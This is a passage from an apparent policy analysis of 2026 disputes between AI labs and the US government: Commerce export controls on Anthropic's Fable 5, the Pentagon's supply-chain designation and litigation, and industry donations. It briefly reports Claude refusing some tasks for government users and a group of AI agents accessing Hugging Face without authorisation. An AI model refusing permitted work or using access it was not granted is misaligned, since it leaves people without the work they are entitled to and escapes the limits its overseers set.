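Lawyers doubted that either power extended this far. Users of Fable 5 send questions and get answers, but never receive the model itself. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it. Rules about particular countries' intelligence services are also an odd basis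 for a ban that covered every foreign national, including those from allied countries.

Commerce might reply, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, that access could amount to handing over some of the technology, because a developer can train its own model on another model's answers (distillation). But BIS has said that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release. Its rules also don't treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the US as an export, even though a skilled engineer might work out the source code from it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the letter on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

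Security specialists raised a different objection. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had exposed a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but dozens of security executives signed a letter organised by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, that called the capability normal for any model that writes secure code. Chris Wysopal, a signatory and co-founder of the security company Veracode, said that taking the models offline hurt defenders as well as attackers.

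Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June with 12 questions about the decision. They asked whether rival models had the same capability and whether Commerce had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). One of the four was Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the FRONTIER Act a few weeks later.

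### The government's case

The danger was real enough that Anthropic itself had kept Mythos from the public. Mayer Brown criticised the legal theory but found a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. Dean Ball, who wrote the administration's AI Action Plan and was about to join OpenAI, called the government's concerns "100 percent legitimate" but thought officials were probably overreacting. In July a large group of AI agents accessed the developer platform Hugging Face without authorisation, which made fears about autonomous hacking harder to dismiss.

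Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration also said Anthropic had failed to respond seriously after Amazon raised the problem. Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence. If the administration's account is right, an abrupt order is easier to defend. But the main dispute was whether this jailbreak made Fable 5 more dangerous than models already on sale, and the government published no test results that could settle it.

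Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon, so the restriction could have been punishment. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used it to taunt the company, though he doesn't run the Commerce Department. But two weeks later, officials also asked OpenAI, which was on better terms with the White House, to hold back its newest models. That makes a general fear of hacking a more plausible motive, although it doesn't explain why officials gave Anthropic an order but only made a request of OpenAI.

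### How the restrictions ended

On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, but reserved the right to change the list at any time. He wrote that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but he did not elaborate. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day, after 18 days offline according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

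On the first day its models were offline, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process, and that "this action does not adhere to those principles". This is hard to reconcile with the idea that dependence silences every lab. Its tone was warmer by 26 June, when a spokesperson said the company was pleased with the progress. Anthropic may have been holding back during a negotiation, or it may have been responding as any company would to getting half of what it wanted.

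### OpenAI's release

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna |
| Stage | After release | Before general release |
| Government action | Letter requiring a licence | Request, with no formal order |
| First users allowed | None, then over 100 organisations for Mythos 5 | About 20 partners |
| General release | 1 July, for Fable 5 | July |

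OpenAI showed the government what GPT-5.6 could do before launch, then limited the first release at the government's request. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" and the best route to wider access, in a statement quoted by Mayer Brown. The Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank, says Lutnick called the company with a warning. If that account is right, the government's actions were jawboning, since an official made a direct request and warned the company.

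During the review, OpenAI said that such reviews were not sustainable. The day after announcing the wide release, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that the review had been "a very productive process". If OpenAI had chosen its words out of fear of losing the approval, one would expect it to have praised the review before the release and complained afterwards. But Altman also talked about improving the process "next time", and a company that expects another review has reason to be polite after the first. He may also have been sincere.

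The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release, according to Axios, so there was no formal decision a company could challenge in court.

### What companies believed would follow a refusal

Under the order, a lab may decline a review. At the public hearing in July, Representative Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked whether the government could make the next lab come forward. Kessler, the head of the licensing office, answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's process.

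Kessler, however, was talking about labs that refuse testing and did not mention labs that criticise the White House. The evidence that companies also feared speaking is a Politico report from late June, which said they were wary of pressing the White House in case it retaliated. The Next Web and PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) relayed the report. The adviser who described the companies as "walking on eggshells" qualified the remark with "a little bit".

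This is the most direct testimony that AI companies held back, because it describes people avoiding a specific act for fear of a specific response. But the adviser, who works with the labs, was describing how they seemed to feel, and no named executive has confirmed the account. The two retellings rest on the same interviews, so they don't corroborate each other. The people Politico spoke to also wanted formal rules, and describing a frightened industry helped their case. Their anonymity is consistent with fear, but sources in Washington often ask for it anyway.

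Politico published its report two weeks after the restriction on Anthropic, when companies had the most reason to be nervous. The report does not show how they felt before June or after the restrictions ended.

A lab might hesitate to press the White House for clearer rules because it would bear the whole cost of a resulting shutdown, while every lab would share the benefit of the rules. At its third-quarter revenue rate of $16.96 billion, Anthropic takes in about $184 million a day. If a new model accounted for a tenth of that, 18 days offline would cost about $330 million. If pressing the White House raised the chance of such a shutdown by five percentage points, the expected cost, by this rough calculation, would be about $17 million.

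That gives companies a reason to let a trade association speak for them. Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association told Politico, under his own name, that there was "a real need for a formal process". But trade associations routinely make such requests, so his statement does not show that the association's members were afraid to speak for themselves.

A lab that fears losing permission to release a model has reason to say more about its tests and safeguards, and to complain less about how officials reach their decisions. Officials stopped Fable 5 because they thought it unsafe, and Altman told CNBC that a company now has to be confident in its safety claims.

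### Asking for rules

Much of the industry had supported Trump because he promised to leave AI alone. By late June, executives at frontier labs were telling Politico that his case-by-case approach did more damage than anything Biden had proposed. One called it "a de facto European-style licensing regime". Biden's last export rule would have restricted exports of chips and model weights to certain countries, but his administration never tried to block a release within the US. Lekas said the industry was preparing a coordinated push for a framework in an executive order or legislation.

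The change is less contradictory than it looks, because a published rule restricts officials as well as companies. If the government sets a threshold in advance, a lab can test its model against it before launch, and officials have to explain why they stopped one model but not another with the same score. The request also predates the June restrictions. In May, an industry source told Axios that companies needed clarity and didn't want to improvise a process for every new model.

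Other critics feared that formal review would make the problem worse. In July the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argued that requiring approval before release would let officials punish companies they disliked. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes a similar worry, that the administration might use licences to censor models or extract other favours. Formal review could therefore reduce companies' dependence or deepen it, depending on the rules. A narrow test with a deadline and a right of appeal would leave officials less room to reward or punish companies, while a broad test without those safeguards would make the occasional threat of punishment permanent.

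### The unpublished framework

Several companies agreed to the White House's unpublished testing framework on 4 August. Forlini (2026), in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only participating companies would know the details. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that outsiders could not learn which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be.

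Publishing the tests could show attackers which abilities worry the government most, but keeping them secret favours the large companies that have read the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials largely left developers of open models out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the text published. Without the text, outsiders cannot check whether officials treat a critic's model the same way as other companies' models.

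CAISI has become weaker as reviews have become more important. In *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, the Associated Press found in November 2026 that the centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters hope this arrangement will bring the centre more money and influence. Critics fear that politics will shape its findings, which would make it harder for a lab to tell a technical objection from a political one. OpenAI had publicly asked for more money and support for the centre, so it was willing to seek stronger government testing while its own models faced review.

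The accord that several labs signed at the White House in September is also voluntary. CNA reports that at a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. These commitments cover how companies monitor their own models and do not limit what Commerce can do to a release.

The FTC has also opened an investigation into several AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the White House's AI task force. He has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). His warning is a common argument in competition policy, and there is no evidence that any company's lobbying prompted the investigation.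 But a lab thinking of asking for stricter safety rules now knows that the official investigating the industry is suspicious of such requests.

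## The Pentagon dispute with Anthropic and the price of open disagreement

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, is the best-documented case of an AI company losing federal business after publicly disagreeing with officials. Other labs may have concluded that criticism could lose them business too. But Anthropic both refused a contract term and criticised government policy, and only a penalty for the criticism bears directly on whether dependence on the government softens what companies say.

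### The exchange of October 2025

In October 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, published an essay about his fear of what advanced AI might become. David Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed the company for a rush of state AI laws. He later denied that the White House was targeting Anthropic, noting that the administration had approved Claude for use across the government.

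Amodei replied on 21 October with a statement that stressed agreement. He praised the AI Action Plan, mentioned Anthropic's defence contract and endorsed remarks by Vice President Vance. He also defended California's SB 53, pointing out that it exempted smaller companies, and gave up none of the positions that Sacks had attacked. Any company accused of hostility would list its points of agreement, so the statement is only slight evidence of restraint.

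### How the talks failed

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic later told a court that in September 2025 the Pentagon had insisted on having Claude for "all lawful uses", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The contract dispute therefore began before Sacks's post.

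Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Amodei told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

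Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected to any supplier having a veto over military operations. On 9 January 2026 he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, not only Anthropic's. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, also had practical worries. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use, but officers who depend on a model in combat have good reason to want such questions settled in advance.

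At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it didn't, he would label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat Anthropic as either a danger to national security or essential to it. On 26 February, Amodei said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

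### The ban and the government's reasons

The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Defense Department and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and barred military contractors from doing business with it, even business unrelated to defence. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws. No US company had publicly received such a designation before, according to *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report published by Newsmax.

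Michael gave the department's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, that the model might degrade as the company introduced new data, and that the department would be relying on a "black box" that a hostile company controlled. He argued that the risk had grown because Anthropic insisted on limits stricter than the law, wanted a say in operational decisions, questioned a permitted use, and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" while private talks continued.

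Two days after the date on that memo, Michael emailed Amodei a revised contract and wrote that "we are very close here", but they did not reach a deal.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the designations rested on different laws.

| Date | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March 2026 | Federal district court, San Francisco | Temporarily blocks Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and one designation |
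| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington (the D.C. Circuit) | Refuses to suspend the other designation, but speeds up the case |
| 27 August | District court | Rules for Anthropic on most claims, including retaliation for speech |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the other designation, 2 to 1 |

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, applied a law about the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and held that Anthropic did not meet that definition. The law before the D.C. Circuit covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop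 sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish a US company that openly builds safety limits into its product, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

The judges also weighed the technical evidence differently. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot reach or alter a model after delivering it, and the government stopped claiming otherwise. The D.C. Circuit thought it enough that Anthropic trains the models and could supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Katsas worried that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". The majority noted that Claude had already refused some tasks for government users. Lin had given little weight to one such problem, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, because the agency was using the commercial version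 and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix it.

Defence contractors must still keep Claude out of their Pentagon work, because one valid designation is enough to bar it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises them to treat the FASCSA designation as an active requirement despite the California ruling.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor, and had ignored evidence of retaliation. The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is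 Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November.

### Was it the contract or the criticism?

A company that rejects a buyer's terms can expect to lose the sale, even if it has never commented on policy. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) distinguishes punishment for refusing to take part in something from punishment for speech, and finds evidence of the latter in Trump's "woke" label and Hegseth's complaints about "sanctimonious rhetoric".

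Lin also found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. The company's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the department gave it a top-secret clearance and praised its work. Officials first mentioned a supply-chain risk after the dispute reached the press, and acted the day after Amodei's public refusal. In his memo, Michael also listed Anthropic's conduct in the press among his reasons for distrusting the company.

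The D.C. Circuit majority concluded that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its advocacy on AI policy. Good evidence supports that view too. In his ultimatum, Hegseth asked Anthropic to accept the term but did not ask it to stop its advocacy. The department had also given Anthropic a contract soon after Amodei opposed the moratorium on state AI laws.

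Michael's "very close" email fits either account. Lin thought that officials who truly feared sabotage would not have been about to sign a contract. But they may have been using the designation, however heavy-handedly, to get better terms, in which case their motive would not have been Anthropic's speech.

The contract dispute probably caused the break, and Anthropic's public criticism probably made the penalty harsher. Anthropic's refusal of the clause explains why the department stopped buying Claude, but it doesn't easily explain why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from using Claude in unrelated work. But the criticism that angered officials was about military uses of Claude and came during a negotiation over those uses, so the case is weaker evidence of what would happen to a lab that asked for mandatory safety testing.

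In an internal memo that The Information published in March, Amodei told staff that the department disliked Anthropic partly because it had not supported Trump and had backed AI regulation. He was an interested party writing in anger, but the memo shows that the head of a frontier lab believed its policy positions had hurt its standing with the government.

### What the First Amendment protects

To prove First Amendment retaliation in the California court, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still have won by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. Lin ruled for Anthropic on every point. The government did not contest that its actions would deter an ordinary person, but that test is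 hypothetical, and meeting it does not establish that any company actually held back from speaking.

Government contractors have this protection too, though courts weigh it against the government's needs as a buyer. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court applied that balancing test to a trash hauler who had criticised the county officials he worked for. According to Parloff (2026), the Justice Department relied on the same line of cases at a July hearing in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. Lin answered that the government had gone beyond a buyer's powers, and that Anthropic would win under the balancing test anyway.

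The doctrine of unconstitutional conditions bars the government from making people give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit, even one it could refuse them. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV had to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government may choose what it funds, but it may not use that funding to control what recipients say elsewhere. An "all lawful uses" clause mostly describes what the department is buying, but a clause requiring Amodei to stop publishing essays about surveillance would almost certainly be unconstitutional.

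Two other Supreme Court cases deal with informal pressure, or jawboning. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable, thanked them for their cooperation and mentioned its power to recommend prosecution. A distributor stopped selling the listed books. The Court held that the commission's veiled threats amounted to unconstitutional censorship, even though the commission could not ban a book itself.

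In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association claimed that New York's insurance regulator had pressed insurers to drop it because it advocated for gun rights. She had allegedly offered to go easy on one insurer's unrelated violations if it complied. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that, if the claims were true, she had violated the First Amendment. Hegseth's ban similarly pressed Anthropic's business partners to leave it. Lin cited *Vullo* in rejecting the government's argument that a contract dispute involves no speech.

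Courts usually defer to the executive on national security because judges lack the expertise and access to intelligence needed to assess the danger. At the D.C. Circuit's May hearing, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth and suggested that distrust of a supplier and the unpredictability of AI might be enough to justify the supply-risk label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin also accepted that the government deserved deference, but she found too little evidence in the record to justify the measures.

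Deference matters most when officials have mixed motives, because a plausible security reason can outweigh signs of resentment. Many of the approvals AI companies need, including those for chip exports and model releases, involve national security.

### Why silence leaves nothing to sue over

A lab that deletes a criticism from a comment letter because it has an export licence pending has no retaliation claim, since it has not spoken and officials have not penalised it. No one has made the licence conditional on silence or sent the lab a coercive message like those in *Bantam Books* and *Vullo*. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled that people who said the Army's surveillance of civilians discouraged them from speaking could not sue, because they could not show a specific harm or threat. The exception the Court made in the Lakewood newsrack case probably does not cover chip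 exports.

Anthropic could sue because it had spoken out and officials had announced their response on social media. The number of lawsuits is therefore a poor measure of how often companies hold back.

### What the dispute cost

Anthropic lost some business immediately. Its defence agreement had been worth up to $200 million over two years. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about continuing to work with it.

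Anthropic told the California court that if all the measures remained in force, it could lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and its 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic made this forecast while seeking an injunction, and Lin blocked the broadest measures within a month. In its April order, the D.C. Circuit described a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

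Government contracts provide less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to a Reuters report in Mint. At the company's third-quarter rate, 1 per cent of a year's revenue is about $680 million. If "multiple billions" meant $3 billion, the loss would be a little over 4 per cent of that revenue. Agencies may have bought more before the ban, so the 1 per cent figure could understate what Anthropic lost.

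Other customers more than made up for any losses. In his October 2025 statement, Amodei put annualised revenue at $7 billion, and the rate in the third quarter of 2026 was almost ten times that. These figures measure sales, not the number of business customers, and sales might have grown even faster without the dispute. The designation did not keep investors away either. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 19 November 2026 in the largest share offering ever, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

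The next day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk because it barred uses such as weapons development (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The shares were falling at the time, but they had already dropped from $115.10 to $97.17 during their first day of trading, so his remarks don't explain the whole decline.

Anthropic also kept its access to the government. The Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to the same report. In April Amodei discussed Mythos with senior White House officials, and he had dinner with Trump that autumn. Officials who need a company's product have a reason to limit how harshly they punish it. A smaller lab, or one that relied more on federal contracts, might not recover so easily.

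The ban affected other companies too. Trade associations told the California court that contractors had ended contracts, frozen partnerships and faced the cost of rebuilding products that used Claude, and that their members feared similar treatment without warning. The associations were supporting Anthropic, so they had reason to emphasise the damage. In *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*, the Associated Press quoted Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association as saying that the Pentagon's actions and the April ruling had created "substantial business uncertainty".

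### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warned in its October 2026 prospectus that its positions on AI safety could get it "disproportionately or selectively targeted", according to Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026). The company listed investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment over government contracts and staff visas, Stanciuc reports. It also said it had supported political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and expected to continue.

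The prospectus discusses the designation, the June export controls and the FTC's inquiry. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the Pentagon dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the case ended, and might lead customers to delay purchases or buy elsewhere. The FTC inquiry covers AI companies across the industry, so it is poor evidence that officials singled out Anthropic. Selective enforcement would be easier to see if the agency acted against one company but not another that had done much the same.

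Companies write risk factors largely to protect themselves from lawsuits. Investors who lose money can sue over a risk the company failed to disclose, but can rarely sue over one it overstated. A warning about retaliation therefore does not show that retaliation is likely. SpaceX also warned in its prospectus that worse relations with federal agencies could hurt its business, though Mint found Anthropic's warning broader.

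Statements of fact in a prospectus are better evidence, because a company can be liable if they are false. Anthropic wrote that its views "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures", and the past criticism is easy to confirm. Its statement that it expects to keep speaking out is also some evidence, since investors might have a claim if it had already decided to stop. But Anthropic did not promise to be equally blunt, so it could soften its tone without contradicting the prospectus.

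Anthropic was already polite towards the Pentagon. After winning in court in August, the company said it was still focused on "working productively with the government", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

### What rivals did

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. In his internal memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that the department's other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Those suppliers may have feared the consequences of objecting, but they may also have thought that elected governments should decide how to use the technology, or wanted the business.

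Some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, in a personal capacity. Four trade associations filed another, among them the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Software and Information Industry Association. The docket lists no brief from OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI in its own name.

Fear of being seen opposing the administration could explain why the four labs stayed out. However, companies often leave litigation over industry-wide questions to trade associations, and these four also had a commercial reason not to get involved, since a ban on Claude left more government work for them. The associations openly opposed the Pentagon, so their members were probably not too afraid to let anyone object on their behalf.

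## What companies give in return

A bargain would require officials to get something they want too. They gain little credit from a lab's silence, because voters don't notice criticism that was never published. Money, praise, investment and promises are more visible, and AI companies and their executives have provided all four since Trump's re-election. But most of these also have ordinary business explanations, and the largest known political donation from a frontier lab's own funds went to a group that opposes White House policy.

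### Investment, praise and cheap software

Trump announced Stargate at the White House in January 2025 with OpenAI's Sam Altman and the heads of Oracle and SoftBank beside him. The partners said they intended to invest $500 billion over four years. OpenAI needed the computing power anyway, so Trump's main gain was a share of the credit.

At a White House dinner that September, Mark Zuckerberg told Trump that Meta would invest at least $600 billion in the US through 2028. A microphone then picked up Zuckerberg telling Trump he hadn't been sure which number the president wanted. Zuckerberg later said he had given Trump's staff two figures for different periods. At the same dinner, Altman thanked Trump for being pro-business.

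Presidents of both parties like to appear with companies that are building things, as Joe Biden did with chipmakers. Philanthropic pledges are also common. According to the White House (2025), more than 60 organisations signed a pledge in June 2025 to support AI education. *Major Organizations Commit to Supporting AI Education* (White House, 2025) includes Google's commitment of $1 billion for education and job training. Such programmes also introduce students to a company's products.

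In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies their chatbots for $1 for a year. Google then offered its own for 47 cents, and xAI for 42 cents. The labs had a commercial reason to do this, since software companies often sell cheaply at first to customers who will find it hard to leave. The discount also did little to protect Anthropic, as Trump told every agency to stop using its products six months later.

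### The inauguration and the ballroom

Altman gave $1 million of his own money to Trump's 2025 inauguration, and Google also gave $1 million. Corporate gifts to inaugurations are routine. Microsoft, for example, donated to Biden's in 2021.

Paying for a new White House ballroom is less routine. In October 2026 the Washington Post published a leaked list of $333 million in private commitments to the project. Nvidia and Apple had each promised $25 million, Microsoft $10 million, and Amazon and Meta $5 million each, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump White House ballroom donor list revealed*. Google's $22 million was part of a legal settlement with Trump, who had sued after YouTube suspended his account in 2021. Engadget's *Trump ballroom's biggest donors were overwelmingly tech and telecom companies* (2026) reports that technology, telecom and crypto donors together gave more than $183 million,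 over half the total, and that campaign finance rules don't require anyone to disclose such gifts.

Nvidia became a donor to Trump's ballroom about three months after it reached a deal with him on chip sales to China, and it asked for anonymity. Anonymity would be a strange choice for a company trying to show its loyalty publicly, though the president could presumably still learn who had paid. Nvidia told Reuters that its support was independent of any business interests (*Nvidia, Apple each gave $25mn for Trump's ballroom, Washington Post reports*, 2026). The White House called the alleged conflicts of interest fake. The Washington Post found that about half the money came from companies with federal contracts in Trump's second term, or from their executives, but said its reporting did not show that donations had led to favours.

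OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not among the larger donors listed in The New Republic's *We Now Have a List of Trump’s Ballroom Donors*. OpenAI needed chips for the Gulf while the White House was raising money for the ballroom, so its absence would be surprising if companies gave mainly because they depend on approvals. OpenAI may have had less cash to spare than Nvidia or Apple, and its president had just made a large gift through another channel.

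### Super PACs and personal money

In September 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money directly to candidates. *Trump's biggest donors in 2025 were AI CEOs and relatives of criminals* (Lubin, 2026) reports that Brockman had previously made political gifts of around $2,700. The couple's $25 million was nearly a quarter of what MAGA Inc. raised between July and late December 2025, according to *Trump's super PAC builds $300 million cash stockpile, fueling unrivaled fundraising pace* (Schouten, 2026).

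OpenAI says the Brockmans' donations are personal, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*. The distinction matters legally, but an official grateful to Brockman could still help OpenAI in return. Fotak and colleagues' study of tariff exemptions gives donors some reason to expect such help. However, Trump had published his AI Action Plan two months before the gift, so Brockman may have been rewarding a policy he already liked. Brockman praised the president for dealing directly with the AI community and for a "growth-focused mindset".

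The Brockmans also gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC network founded in August 2025 to support light federal regulation and also backed by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, among others. The network spent at least $54 million on the midterms, and 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report. The network's position is close to the White House's, but it supported Democrats as well as Republicans. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) describes the donors' aim as influencing AI bills in Congress. The donors would have this ordinary reason to fund candidates even if the labs needed nothing from the executive branch.

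*Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told OpenAI's staff he no longer intended to give Leading the Future another $25 million, calling the matter a distraction. Employees had objected strongly after the network helped defeat Alex Bores, the author of New York's RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary. Staff opinion can therefore limit what a lab's leaders do for their political allies, even with their own money.

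According to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), Elon Musk spent far more, at more than $445 million, including roughly $224 million to support Republicans in Texas. Musk also has business interests in rockets, satellites and cars, so little of this spending can safely be attributed to xAI's need for approvals.

| Donor | Whose money | Recipient | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
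| Nvidia | Company | White House ballroom | $25 million | October 2025 |
| Google | Company, under a settlement | White House ballroom | $22 million | 2025 |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Personal | MAGA Inc. | $25 million | September 2025 |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Personal | Leading the Future | $25 million | By February 2026 |
| Anthropic | Company | Public First Action | $40 million | February and July 2026 |
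| Dario Amodei | Personal | Public First super PAC | $1 million | May 2026 |

### Anthropic's money for the other side

On 12 February 2026, Anthropic announced its first $20 million for Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards and has affiliated super PACs. In explaining the gift, Anthropic (2026) agreed with the 69% of Americans who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. It said the group's priorities included controls on chip exports and opposition to preemption of state laws unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards. The White House wanted to override state laws, and a month before the announcement it had opened the way for Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China.

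Anthropic was negotiating with the Pentagon at the time, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth delivered his ultimatum 12 days later. A company practising anticipatory restraint would have had good reason to postpone the announcement. In May, Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

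Anthropic gave Public First Action a second $20 million on 21 July, three weeks after the Commerce Department lifted its controls on the company's models. A source told Axios that Anthropic had given nothing more by 30 June, according to *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The company may have been waiting for the controls to end, but it gave the first $20 million in February while its talks with the Pentagon were still under way. The Wall Street Journal said the new gift could restart the company's feud with the White House, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026).

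These donations are among the best evidence against the claim that dependence makes every lab submit. Critics reply that Anthropic wants rules that would hold back its competitors. If so, the donations reflect a business interest as well as conviction. Either way, Anthropic was paying to oppose the administration's policy, and announcing it publicly, while it still needed the administration's goodwill.

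Anthropic limited the offence it might cause. Anthropic (2026) said that Public First Action could not use either donation to influence an election. In April the company set up AnthroPAC, a conventional political action committee to which employees can each contribute up to $5,000 a year. It gives to candidates of both parties, as many corporate committees do, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

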